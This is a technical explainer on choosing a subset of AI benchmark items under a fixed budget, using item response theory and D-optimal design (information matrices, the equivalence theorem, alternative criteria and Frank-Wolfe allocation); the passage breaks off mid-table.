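# Choosing evaluation items under a fixed budget by D-optimal design when capabilities are unknown

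## The measurement problem and the response model

A benchmark for AI systems is a bank of items, each a question or task with a scored response. When the budget doesn't cover running every item on a model, evaluators have to choose a subset, and the choice matters because some items reveal much more about a given model than others. D-optimal design is one method for choosing the subset. It combines item response theory, a psychometric account of how test takers of different ability perform on items of different difficulty, with the statistical theory of experimental design. It selects the items that together give the most precise estimate of the model's capabilities within the budget.

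Evaluators have limited time and money even in routine work. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent whose developers repeatedly re-test it as its prompts and tools change, using a 519-question benchmark that takes about three hours to run. Outside companies, the limit is often money. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), academic groups and AI safety institutes now run out of money before they reach a technical obstacle. Items also differ in cost. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) compared two tasks whose costs differed by a factor of 60. Most of the theory assumes that items cost the same and that the evaluator can run n of the bank's N items. To account for differences in cost, Krumdick and colleagues rank items by their value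 divided by their expected cost.

An evaluator may spend the budget on estimating the model's capabilities, the numbers that underlie its performance on this benchmark and others, or on predicting the pass rate it would have reached on all N items. Krumdick and colleagues make a similar distinction between ability-oriented and task-oriented evaluation. The first aim matters because someone who runs MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, seldom cares about multiple-choice questions themselves.

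An evaluator who runs all N items knows the full score exactly, but the capabilities remain uncertain because they are estimated from a finite number of noisy responses. When n is small, a simple random sample of items gives an unbiased estimate of the full score without any theory of capability, so a more complex selection method is worth using only if it does better. Estimating capabilities, by contrast, always requires a formula that relates capability to passes.

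### From capability to the probability of a pass

Item response theory supplies the formula. Its central move is to describe the test taker and the item by separate numbers, which puts models that have answered different items on a common scale. In the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic or Rasch model, the tested model has one capability θ and the item has one difficulty b:

$$p = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

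Here p is the probability of a pass, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Solving for θ − b gives log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of a pass, or logit, so capability and difficulty are both measured in logits. A model passes 50% of the time when its capability equals the item's difficulty, 73% when its capability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

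The two-parameter logistic model, p = σ(a(θ − δ)), adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the odds of passing change with capability θ around the item's location δ. A model with capability one unit above δ passes the item with probability 0.62 if a = 0.5 and 0.95 if a = 3.

Real items seem to need the second parameter. In *Some Latent Trait Models*, Allan Birnbaum (1968) found that the correlations between items and total score on five paper tests, taken by 3,805 people, varied at least five times as much as sampling error could explain. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted response models to eight safety benchmarks, using up to 192 language models. Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Adding a parameter for lucky guesses improved one common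 measure of fit on only one benchmark and a stricter measure on none. But the language models wrote free-text answers, so the guessing result is weak evidence about four-option multiple choice, where random guessing gets a quarter of the items right on average.

One capability per model is often too few. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each benchmark and asked how many common factors lay behind the eight, one factor accounted for 47% of the variance between models and three accounted for 77%. The multidimensional form of the model allows for this:

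$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{a}\cdot\boldsymbol{\theta} - b)$$

The capability vector θ now holds d numbers, one for each capability. The item's discrimination is also a vector, a, whose entries (the loadings) measure how strongly each capability affects the logit. The product a·θ is the sum of each loading times the matching capability. The difficulty b remains a single number, and a larger b makes the item harder for every model. With one capability, b equals a times the item's location δ, so b is no longer itself a location on the capability scale.

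Suppose the two capabilities are coding and mathematical reasoning, and a model has θ = (1.0, −0.5). An item has loadings a = (1.2, 0.8) and difficulty b = 0.3. Then a·θ = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, the logit is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the pass probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62. A second model with θ = (1.8, −1.7) is much better at coding and much worse at mathematics, but it also has a·θ = 0.8. The two models therefore have the same pass probability on any item with these loadings, and no number of such items can distinguish them.

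### The information in a response

To choose items, the evaluator needs a measure of how much a response to each would narrow down θ. Write y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a failure, and z for the logit a·θ − b. The logarithm of the probability of the observed response is

$$\ell = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) = yz - \log(1+e^{z})$$

Its derivative with respect to z is y − p, the gap between what happened and what the formula predicted. Since z changes with θ at the rate a, the gradient with respect to θ is (y − p)a. The Fisher information matrix is the expected value of this gradient multiplied by its own transpose. The only random part is (y − p)², whose expectation is the variance of a pass/fail outcome, p(1 − p). Hence, for one item,

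$$I(\boldsymbol{\theta}) = p(1-p)\,\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^{\top}$$

The matrix aaᵀ has d rows and d columns, and its entry in row j and column k is the product of the j-th and k-th loadings. For the item above, p(1 − p) = 0.235, and the information matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.338 & 0.226 \\ 0.226 & 0.150 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each diagonal entry measures how much information the response would give about one capability if the evaluator already knew the other. The off-diagonal entries reflect how much the item mixes the two capabilities.

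The loadings fix the direction of the information, and the factor p(1 − p) fixes its amount. This factor peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. About 25 items at p = 0.99 therefore provide as much information as one item at p = 0.5 with the same loadings. Outcomes are noisiest at p = 0.5, which by itself would make such items less informative, but the pass probability also rises most steeply there. Its slope per unit of logit and the variance of the outcome both equal p(1 − p). Information is the squared slope divided by the variance, which leaves one factor of p(1 − p).

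A high discrimination therefore helps only near the item's location. With one capability, the information is a²p(1 − p). For a model exactly at the location, an item of discrimination 1 gives 0.25 and an item of discrimination 3 gives 2.25. For a model two units away, the figures are 0.105 and 0.022, so the more discriminating item gives only a little over a fifth as much information as the other. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, saw a milder version of this in HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, where discrimination raised information strongly close to the model's ability and only modestly far from it.

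Information adds up over items under one assumption, which psychometricians call local independence: given θ, the outcome on one item does not alter the odds on another. The probability of a whole set of responses is then a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the matrices sum too:

$$M(\boldsymbol{\theta}) = \sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbf{a}_i\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}$$

Ten questions about the same passage can violate the assumption, as can ten agent tasks that depend on the same unreliable tool. The sum then usually overstates how much the evaluator has learned.

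By the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimator (one that is right on average) of a single capability can have a variance below 1/M, where M is the summed information. The corresponding standard error is 1/√M, which *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) tracks as an adaptive test of a language model proceeds. If the model has a 0.5 probability of passing each of 100 Rasch items, M is 25 and the standard error is 0.20 logits. If the probability is 0.9, M is 9 and the standard error is 0.33, and the evaluator would need 278 such items to get back to 0.20.

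With several capabilities, the inverse matrix M⁻¹ takes the place of 1/M, and its diagonal entries bound the variances of the separate capabilities. Suppose the evaluator runs 50 items like the one above and 50 with loadings (0.3, 1.4), on which the model has even odds. The sum is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 18.0 & 16.5 \\ 16.5 & 32.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and inverting it gives standard errors of 0.32 for coding and 0.24 for mathematics. Had the evaluator known the mathematics score beforehand, the figure for coding would have been 0.24; the rest is the price of having to disentangle the two. A hundred items of the first kind alone would give a matrix with no inverse and no bound at all. Comparing whole matrices requires some rule for reducing each to a single number, and D-optimality uses the determinant.

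Maximum-likelihood estimation chooses the capability vector that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. For a fixed set of items whose loadings cover every capability, the error of this estimate approaches a normal distribution with covariance M⁻¹ as the number of responses grows, and the bound then describes the actual error well. The approximation is less reliable for short tests. For example, a model that passes every item has no finite estimate, because a larger θ always fits better. Lee and Li (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing*, keep the estimate inside a bounded region, such as −3 to 3 on each capability, while Krumdick and colleagues add a prior distribution that pulls it towards the values typical of earlier models.

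With an estimate in hand, the evaluator can return to the second aim, the full score. The raw pass rate on the chosen items will not do, since a selection that seeks out even odds yields a pass rate near one half for weak and strong models alike. She and Lin therefore reconstruct the score. They keep the observed results and fill in each item that they did not run with its predicted pass probability:

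$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i\in S} y_i + \sum_{i\notin S} p_i(\hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}})\Big)$$

where S is the set of items run. If a model passes 52 of 100 chosen items and the formula predicts an average of 0.80 on the other 400, the reconstructed score is (52 + 320)/500, or 74.4%.

Such a reconstruction can be accurate despite errors that would spoil a capability estimate. A small error in the estimated θ changes the predicted score only through its component along one direction, the average of p(1 − p)a over the missing items. Mistaking some coding ability for mathematical ability may therefore barely change the predicted score. The best items for estimating capabilities need not be the best for predicting scores. Krumdick and colleagues wanted to predict results on unseen tasks, and after preliminary experiments they chose a criterion that minimises the variance of predictions.

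The use of information to choose test items is much older than language models. Frederic Lord (1953), in *An Application of Confidence Intervals and of Maximum Likelihood*, derived the maximum-likelihood estimate of an examinee's ability and its standard error, and drew some conclusions about the best level of difficulty. Birnbaum addressed test design directly in a 1957 report for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine and in chapters published in 1968. Birnbaum used the logistic curve, which after rescaling stays within 0.01 of the normal curve then in use and is far easier to work with. The 1968 text defines the information in a test score by dividing the rate at which the expected score rises with ability by the score's standard deviation and squaring the result. This let test designers compute a test's precision from its items before anyone took it. Van der Linden and Glas (2010),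 in *Elements of Adaptive Testing*, summarise the main result that, when guessing is impossible, the best item has the highest discrimination available and a difficulty equal to the examinee's ability.

### Calibration, then measurement

That rule requires the item parameters, which evaluators can't determine just by reading a question. They first estimate the parameters from the responses of earlier models, a stage called calibration. They then select items and use them to measure a new model.

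| Stage | Responses available | Unknown | Treated as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Earlier models on most or all items | Every earlier model's θ; every item's a and b | The form of the response model |
| Selection | None yet from the new model | The new model's θ | Estimates of a and b |
| Measurement | The new model on the n chosen items | The new model's θ | Estimates of a and b |

Calibration involves estimating far more unknowns than measuring a new run does. She and Lin calibrated on 287 earlier runs of their 519 questions. With two capabilities, that means estimating 1,557 item parameters and 574 capability values from at most 148,953 passes and failures. Measuring a new run then means estimating two numbers, with the item parameters held fixed. Birnbaum described a way to calibrate by alternating between item parameters and abilities. The method starts with abilities based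 on the examinees' ranking by raw score, finds the item parameters that fit best, re-estimates the abilities from those parameters, and repeats.

The data also do not determine the origin, scale or orientation of the capability axes. Adding a constant vector c to every model's capabilities and a·c to each item's difficulty leaves all pass probabilities unchanged. Stretching or rotating the axes also leaves them unchanged if the loadings change to match. Calibration therefore sets the axes by convention, commonly by giving the capabilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the earlier models, so a value such as θ = 1.0 has meaning only relative to a particular calibration.

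Human tests could be calibrated on many test takers. Birnbaum reports that Lord fitted 90 items to 3,000 examinees. AI benchmarks have far more items than models to calibrate on. Krumdick and colleagues had 109,564 items and trained on 55 models at a time. Some model pools are larger, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites metabench, a compressed benchmark calibrated on more than 5,000 model records, but Krumdick and colleagues point out that this count includes variants of the same models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that plain maximum-likelihood calibration is usually unstable with few test takers per item, so they stabilize theirs with priors on the item parameters. Most theory of item selection doesn't address this problem. Lee and Li, for instance, assume that the item parameters are known from prior calibration.

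Even with perfect item parameters, the evaluator does not know the new model's θ when choosing items, and every weight p(1 − p) in the information matrix depends on θ. The example item has a weight of 0.235 for the model with θ = (1.0, −0.5). For a weaker model with θ = (−2, −1), the pass probability is 0.03 and the weight is 0.028, about an eighth as much.

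## What makes a choice of items D-optimal

We first assume that the evaluator knows the model's capability vector θ, even though θ is what the evaluation is meant to measure. This fixes every weight p(1 − p) in the information matrix, so choosing items becomes a well-defined mathematical problem. Its solution is the standard for judging selections made without knowing θ.

An allocation w assigns each item a share wᵢ of the budget. The shares are non-negative and add up to 1. Items with the same loadings and difficulty are interchangeable, so it is often simpler to give one share to each type of item. The average information per item run is

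$$M(w) = \sum_i w_i\, I_i(\boldsymbol{\theta})$$

and a test of n items has information nM(w). A D-optimal allocation maximises log det M(w), the logarithm of the determinant.

A share of 0.37 in a test of 50 items means 18.5 items, and a test can't include half an item. Statisticians still work with fractional shares because they make the problem far easier. According to *Removal of Redundant Candidate Points for the Exact D-Optimal Design Problem* (Harman and Rosa, 2025), algorithms can find a nearly optimal fractional design for most problems with up to several million candidates, while finding the best whole-number design is a hard integer problem. In a benchmark, an evaluator normally runs each item once, so a type's share also can't exceed the number of items of that type in the bank divided by n.

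### What the determinant measures

With several capabilities, the values of θ that are compatible with the responses form an ellipsoid around the estimate:

$$n(\boldsymbol{\theta}-\hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}})^{\top} M(w)\,(\boldsymbol{\theta}-\hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}}) \le c$$

The constant c sets the confidence level and is 5.99 for 95% confidence with two capabilities. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to 1/√(nᵈ det M(w)), where d is the number of capabilities, so the largest determinant gives the smallest ellipsoid. The earlier test, with 50 items loading (1.2, 0.8) and 50 loading (0.3, 1.4), has a total information matrix with a determinant of about 304, and its 95% ellipse covers 1.08 square logits.

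To compare two allocations, statisticians use the D-efficiency, which measures an allocation w against the optimal one, w\*:

$$\text{D-efficiency}(w) = \left(\frac{\det M(w)}{\det M(w^*)}\right)^{1/d}$$

Doubling the number of items multiplies the determinant of nM(w) by 2ᵈ, so taking the d-th root converts the ratio of determinants into a ratio of test lengths. If an allocation has an efficiency of 0.8, then 100 items allocated that way give the same determinant as 80 allocated optimally. Somogyi, Rosa and Harman (2024) interpret efficiency the same way, in terms of the number of trials, in *A Randomized Exchange Algorithm for Optimal Design of Multi-Response Experiments*.

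Two mathematical properties make the criterion convenient. One is that log det M(w) is concave in w. Suppose the evaluator moves a fraction α of the budget from an allocation with invertible matrix M₀ to one with matrix M₁. Then

$$\log\det\big((1-\alpha)M_0+\alpha M_1\big) = \log\det M_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d}\log(1-\alpha+\alpha\beta_j)$$

where the βⱼ are the eigenvalues of M₀⁻¹M₁. Each term in the sum is the logarithm of a linear function of α, so each is concave, and so is the total. The objective therefore has no local peaks apart from the global one. The curve is strictly concave unless every βⱼ equals 1, which means that all optimal allocations share one information matrix, even when their shares differ.

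The other property is that the best allocation doesn't depend on the units of the capabilities. Calibration fixes those units by convention, and another convention would give θ′ = Aθ for some invertible matrix A. The determinant would then become det M(w)/(det A)². The divisor is the same for every allocation, so stretching, rotating or mixing the axes doesn't change which allocation is best.

### From one capability to two

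With a single capability, none of this is needed because M(w) is a single number. It is the average of the items' information values, weighted by their shares, so it is largest when all the weight goes to the most informative item. If each item can run only once, the evaluator takes the n most informative items. *Optimal Designs for the Generalized Partial Credit Model* (Bürkner, Schwabe and Holling, 2018) makes the same point in terms of the covariance matrix, whose determinant, with one ability, is the variance of the estimate.

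With two capabilities, the best items depend on each other. Consider a bank with three types of item, all of difficulty 0: coding items with loadings (1, 0), mathematics items with loadings (0, 1), and mixed items with loadings (1, 1). Write λᵢ for pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and number the types in that order. Then

$$M(w) = \begin{pmatrix} w_1\lambda_1 + w_3\lambda_3 & w_3\lambda_3 \\ w_3\lambda_3 & w_2\lambda_2 + w_3\lambda_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

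$$\det M(w) = w_1w_2\lambda_1\lambda_2 + w_1w_3\lambda_1\lambda_3 + w_2w_3\lambda_2\lambda_3$$

The determinant is a sum over pairs of item types. In general, each pair's term is also multiplied by the squared area of the parallelogram that the two loading vectors span. This area is 1 for all three pairs here, but it is 0 for two types with proportional loadings. The determinant is therefore larger when items are more informative in combination, and it is zero when a design has only one type of item.

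At θ = (0, 0) the model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, so each λ is 1/4 and the determinant is (w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃)/16. Because the shares add up to 1, the sum in parentheses equals (1 − w₁² − w₂² − w₃²)/2, which is largest when the shares are equal. The D-optimal allocation is therefore one third each, with a determinant of 1/48. Other capability vectors change the λs and therefore the optimal allocation.

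Dropping the mixed items and splitting the budget evenly between coding and mathematics lowers the determinant to 1/64. The D-efficiency is then √(48/64), or 0.87, so the test would need about 15% more items to shrink the ellipse to the same area. The standard error of each capability stays the same, at 0.28 logits with 100 items. Using the mixed items reduces the standard error of the sum of the two capabilities from 0.40 to 0.28 but raises that of their difference from 0.40 to 0.49. A smaller ellipsoid means better joint precision, but it need not give a narrower interval for any one capability.

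Choosing items to maximise the trace of M(w), the sum of its diagonal entries, can leave the test unable to separate the capabilities. As in the one-capability case, the trace is a weighted average over the items, so it is highest when the whole budget goes to the items with the largest trace. Here those are the mixed items, with a trace of 0.5 compared with 0.25 for each of the others. Responses to mixed items depend only on the sum of the two capabilities, so the test would leave the difference between them undetermined. The trace ignores the off-diagonal entries, which reflect how far items duplicate each other. Krumdick and colleagues likewise observe that maximising the trace no longer minimises the variance once there are several abilities.

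### The equivalence theorem

In the example, the optimum follows from symmetry. For a bank of thousands of items, the evaluator needs another way to check whether an allocation is optimal, and a 1960 theorem provides one by connecting two criteria. Kirstine Smith used the first in the 1918 dissertation that founded the field of optimal design, where she worked out where to take observations to minimise the largest prediction error of a fitted polynomial, for polynomials up to the sixth degree. Harman and Rosa trace the second, the determinant criterion, to Abraham Wald in 1943. *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1960) proved that minimising the worst prediction variance and maximising the determinant lead to the same designs, provided that the shares can be any fractions.

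Their theorem concerns linear regression with equally noisy observations. It carries over to pass/fail items at a known θ if √λᵢ aᵢ takes the place of the regression variables. Define the sensitivity of item i under allocation w as

$$g_i(w) = \operatorname{trace}\big(M(w)^{-1} I_i\big) = \lambda_i\,\mathbf{a}_i^{\top} M(w)^{-1}\mathbf{a}_i$$

Divided by n, this is the variance of the item's predicted pass probability relative to the variance of its outcome. A high sensitivity marks an item whose pass probability the current design would leave poorly determined. The average sensitivity, weighted by the shares, is always d:

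$$\sum_i w_i\, g_i(w) = \operatorname{trace}\big(M(w)^{-1}M(w)\big) = d$$

The largest sensitivity is therefore at least d. By the theorem, an allocation with an invertible M(w) is D-optimal exactly when no item's sensitivity exceeds d.

The proof has two halves. Suppose that some item has a sensitivity above d, and move a small fraction α of the budget to it. The matrix becomes (1 − α)M(w) + αIᵢ, and at α = 0 the derivative of its log-determinant is

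$$\operatorname{trace}\big(M(w)^{-1}(I_i - M(w))\big) = g_i(w) - d > 0$$

A small enough move improves the design, so w was not optimal.

Conversely, suppose that no sensitivity exceeds d, and let v be any other allocation. Along the straight line from w to v, the log-determinant starts with the slope

$$\operatorname{trace}\big(M(w)^{-1}M(v)\big) - d = \sum_i v_i\, g_i(w) - d \le 0$$

A concave function whose initial slope is zero or negative never rises above its starting value. Hence det M(v) ≤ det M(w), and since v was arbitrary, w is optimal. An optimal allocation also satisfies Smith's criterion, because its largest sensitivity is d and no allocation can have a smaller one.

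For the allocation of one third each at θ = (0, 0),

$$M(w)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -4 \\ -4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Coding and mathematics items each have a sensitivity of 8/4 = 2, and mixed items have (8 + 8 − 4 − 4)/4 = 2. All three equal d, so the design is D-optimal. If the budget is instead split evenly between coding and mathematics items, those items still have a sensitivity of 2, but mixed items have 4, so the evaluator should move some of the budget to mixed items.

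The theorem also shows when a type should get no budget. Under the even split, the mixed items' sensitivity is 2λ₃(1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂), and the split is optimal if this is at most 2. At θ = (0, 0), with the coding and mathematics items unchanged, this holds when λ₃ is at most 1/8. Mixed items of difficulty 1.76 or more would therefore get no budget, although each still carries some information. *Analytic Solutions for D-optimal Factorial Designs under Generalized Linear Models* (2013) proves the general result for designs with one more type than there are parameters.

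Consider the smallest ellipsoid centred on the origin that contains all the vectors √λᵢ aᵢ. By the theorem, the items that receive budget lie on its surface. Most items in a large bank lie in the interior and get no budget. Harman, Filová and Richtárik (2018), in *A Randomized Exchange Algorithm for Computing Optimal Approximate Designs of Experiments*, note that there is always an optimal design with at most 1 + d(d + 1)/2 items, which is seven for three capabilities. An evaluator who can't repeat items has to spread the budget over more items than that.

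The trace form of the sensitivity also covers trials that produce several responses at once, whose information matrices are more than a single vector times its transpose. Somogyi and colleagues prove the theorem for such trials, so an evaluator can treat a group of questions that must run together as one item, if a suitable information matrix for the group is available.

### A certificate for designs that are not quite optimal

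Most computed allocations are only close to optimal, and the sensitivities also show how close. Let M be the matrix of the current allocation and M\* the unknown optimal one. Write μ₁, …, μ_d for the eigenvalues of M⁻¹M\*. Their product is det M\*/det M, and their sum is the trace of M⁻¹M\*. The geometric mean of non-negative numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean, so

$$\left(\frac{\det M^*}{\det M}\right)^{1/d} = \Big(\prod_j \mu_j\Big)^{1/d} \le \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \mu_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i w_i^*\, g_i(w) \le \frac{\max_i g_i(w)}{d}$$

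The left-hand side is the reciprocal of the D-efficiency. Turning the inequality over gives the certificate:

$$\text{D-efficiency}(w) \ge \frac{d}{\max_i g_i(w)}$$

The evaluator can compute the right-hand side without knowing the optimum. Harman and colleagues use it as a stopping rule, ending the computation once it is so close to 1 that continuing has no practical value. The guarantee also covers whole-number designs, because none can beat the best fractional one.

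Far from the optimum, the efficiency that the certificate guarantees can be well below the true efficiency. For the even split without mixed items, it guarantees 2/4 = 0.5, while the true efficiency is 0.87. With shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the mixed items have the largest sensitivity, 2.5, so the guarantee is 0.80, while the true efficiency is 0.98. *Differential evolution variants for Searching D- and A-optimal designs* (Tong, 2022) uses another bound, exp(1 − max gᵢ/d), which is never higher and gives 0.37 and 0.78 here. Near the optimum, the two bounds are almost equal. Tong accepts designs with an efficiency of at least 95%, and with two capabilities both bounds guarantee that level when the largest sensitivity is about 2.10.

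Sensitivities can also rule items out before anyone has found the optimum. Harman and Pronzato (2007), in *Improvements on removing non-optimal support points in D-optimum design algorithms*, write ε for the amount by which the largest sensitivity exceeds d. They prove that no D-optimal design uses an item whose sensitivity is below

$$d\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}-\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(4+\varepsilon-4/d)}}{2}\right)$$

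For the shares 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, ε is 0.5 and the threshold is 1.38. If the bank also held weaker mixed items with loadings (0.5, 0.5) and difficulty 0, their sensitivity would be 0.63, which is below the threshold, so the evaluator could discard them. In tests on sets of 1,000 random points, such deletions made one standard algorithm about 30 times faster. But the rule is safe only for fractional designs with unlimited repetition. A test that uses each item only once may well need the weak mixed items after the strong ones run out. Harman and Rosa point out that even a whole-number design with repetition can include points from inside the ellipsoid.

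### What other criteria buy

D-optimality minimises the volume of the ellipsoid, but other criteria have different goals. A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances of the capability estimates, the trace of M⁻¹. E-optimality minimises the ellipsoid's longest axis. D_s-optimality minimises the determinant of the covariance matrix for only the capabilities of interest, and V-optimality minimises the variance of predictions on a set of target items. The table gives the optimum under each criterion for the three item types at θ = (0, 0), with the standard errors for a budget of 100 items.

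| Criterion | Coding / mathematics / mixed items | Error, coding | Error, mathematics | Error, sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| A | 42% / 42% / 15% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| E | 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| D_s, coding only | 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.20 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| V, mixed items as targets | 0% / 0% / 100% | Undetermined | Undetermined | 0.20 |

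A-optimality gives slightly better estimates of the separate capabilities, and the difference grows when some items are much less informative than others. Suppose the bank has no mixed items, and the model passes half of the coding items but 90% of the mathematics items, which are too easy for it. For a budget of 80 items, the D-optimal test has 40 of each, with standard errors of 0.32 for coding and 0.53 for mathematics. The A-optimal test has 30 coding and 50 mathematics items, with standard errors of 0.37 and 0.47. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that a D-optimal design that uses only as many item types as there are parameters always splits the budget equally among them, however little information one type carries.

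This qualifies the claim in *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing with Optimal Design Criteria for Item Selection* (Mulder and van der Linden, 2009) that selecting items by the determinant tends to even out the variances of the ability estimates. The criterion favours items for the ability measured least precisely, but if all of those items are weak, that ability's variance stays higher than the others. A similar problem can arise at the calibration stage, where *Optimizing calibration designs with uncertainty in abilities* reports a D-optimal design that failed to improve the estimates of item difficulty. If difficulty is the main interest, that paper suggests c-optimality, which minimises the variance of a chosen combination of parameters.

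The A-optimal choice of items depends on the units used to measure each capability. If coding and mathematics items are equally informative and no item tests both, A-optimality and D-optimality both split the budget evenly. Multiplying the coding scale by 3 increases the variance of the coding estimate ninefold and raises the A-optimal share of coding items from 50% to 75%, even though the model and the items are unchanged. The D-optimal split stays even. When the scale is only a convention of calibration, D-optimality is therefore the more defensible default. A-optimality makes sense if the evaluator can say why an error of one unit matters equally on every axis.

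D-optimality and A-optimality often perform alike in practice. Mulder and van der Linden simulated adaptive tests of two abilities with a bank of 200 items. They ran 900 tests per criterion, each with five fixed items and 30 that the program chose using its current ability estimates. The mean squared error, averaged over both abilities, was 0.44 for D-optimality, 0.43 for A-optimality and 0.89 for random selection. They call A-optimality slightly better, but 900 tests are too few to establish a gap of 2%. A simulation by Lin, which *Estimating and Using Block Information in the Thurstonian IRT Model* cites, also found that the two did best among criteria that weight all traits equally. In Mulder and van der Linden's study, E-optimality did worse than random selection, with an error of 1.08. One flaw they identify is that an item with equal loadings adds nothing to the E-optimality criterion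 once the two variances are equal, which is why the mixed items get no budget in the table.

D_s-optimality is for tests in which responses also depend on nuisance capabilities, which the evaluator does not want to measure. With a single capability of interest, it minimises that capability's variance. If that capability is coding and the bank has pure coding items, the criterion selects only those. If the bank has only mathematics and mixed items, the variance of the coding estimate at θ = (0, 0) is 4/(n w₂w₃), which is smallest when each type gets half the budget. Half the test then consists of items that involve no coding, because the evaluator needs a mathematics estimate to interpret the mixed results. Mulder and van der Linden also found that the criterion sometimes selected items that mainly tested the nuisance ability. In their simulation, it reduced the error for the ability of interest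 from 0.43 under D-optimality to 0.38, but raised the error for the other from 0.45 to 0.53. Lee and Li propose adding a criterion for all abilities, with an adjustable weight, to the criterion for the abilities of interest, so that the design does not ignore the nuisance abilities entirely.

V-optimality suits an evaluator who wants to predict results on other items. If P is the sum of aₜaₜᵀ over the target items t, the total variance of their predicted logits is trace(M⁻¹P)/n. Predictions don't depend on how calibration scaled the axes, so this criterion, unlike A-optimality, gives the same answer in any units. Still, Harman and colleagues point out that a change of variables converts this kind of problem into an A-optimal one. The V-optimal allocation depends on the targets. If they are all mixed items, the whole budget goes to mixed items, and the variance of the predicted logit is half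 what it would be under the D-optimal design. If the targets are divided equally among the three types, each type gets one third of the budget, as in the D-optimal design.

Krumdick and colleagues, who chose V-optimality for AI benchmarks, add items one at a time. If J is the information matrix so far, the score of a candidate item i is the amount by which it would reduce the total prediction variance:

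$$s_i = \frac{\lambda_i\,\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}J^{-1}PJ^{-1}\mathbf{a}_i}{1+\lambda_i\,\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}J^{-1}\mathbf{a}_i}$$

The denominator of the V-optimal score is the factor by which adding the item would multiply the determinant of J. D-optimal selection uses only this factor, while the V-optimal score also depends on the targets, through P in its numerator.

Predicting individual items accurately is not quite the same goal as predicting the overall score accurately, because errors on different items can cancel. Small errors in θ affect the overall score only through their component along c, the average of λₜaₜ over the items still to predict. An evaluator who needs only that score can therefore minimise cᵀM⁻¹c, which is c-optimality. Mulder and van der Linden found that c-optimality gave the most accurate results when the aim was to measure one fixed combination of abilities.

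## How Frank-Wolfe allocates the budget

When the evaluator knows θ, every local maximum of the log-determinant is a global maximum, so the evaluator can reach the optimum by repeatedly finding the item with the largest sensitivity and moving some of the budget to it. This is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, or conditional gradient method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956 for general optimisation problems. Henry Wynn in 1970 and Valerii Fedorov in 1972 described versions for experimental design. Zhao and Freund (2020) point out in *Analysis of the Frank-Wolfe Method for Convex Composite Optimization* that Leonid Khachiyan's later algorithm for D-optimal design is the same method.

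The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start from any allocation w with an invertible M(w), such as equal shares for all items.
2. Compute the sensitivity gᵢ(w) of every item in the bank.
3. Find the item k with the largest sensitivity.
4. Stop if g_k − d is small enough.
5. Otherwise multiply every share by 1 − α, add α to the share of item k, and go back to step 2.

The sensitivities matter because they are the gradient of the objective. For an allocation v close to w,

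$$\log\det M(v) \approx \log\det M(w) + \sum_i v_i\, g_i(w) - d$$

The right-hand side is linear in v, so it is largest when v gives the whole budget to item k. The approximation holds only near w, so the algorithm moves part of the way towards that allocation and then recomputes. In optimisation, g_k − d is called the Frank-Wolfe gap. By the certificate d/g_k, an evaluator measuring two capabilities who accepts 99% efficiency can stop once the largest sensitivity is at most 2.02. In *D-optimal designs via a cocktail algorithm*, Yu (2009) stops only when g_k exceeds d by less than one part in a million, which is far stricter than a benchmark needs.

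### How far to move

The best step α has a closed form. One pass/fail item contributes a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its information lies in a single direction. The determinant after the move is then

$$\det\big((1-\alpha)M + \alpha I_k\big) = (1-\alpha)^{d-1}\big(1+\alpha(g_k-1)\big)\det M$$

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\alpha = \frac{g_k-d}{d\,(g_k-1)}$$

This is the step size in Fedorov's algorithm. With one capability it equals 1, so one iteration moves the whole budget to the most informative item.

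For the bank of coding, mathematics and mixed items at θ = (0, 0), the algorithm starts from an even split between coding and mathematics. The sensitivities are then 2 for coding, 2 for mathematics and 4 for mixed items. The step size is (4 − 2)/(2 × 3) = 1/3, which reduces the coding and mathematics shares from 1/2 to 1/3 each and gives the mixed items 1/3. This allocation is D-optimal, so the algorithm stops after one step.

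Such luck depends on the starting point. From shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the algorithm alternates between mixed and mathematics items:

| Moves made | Coding / mathematics / mixed | Largest sensitivity | Guaranteed efficiency | True efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 3.33 (mixed) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
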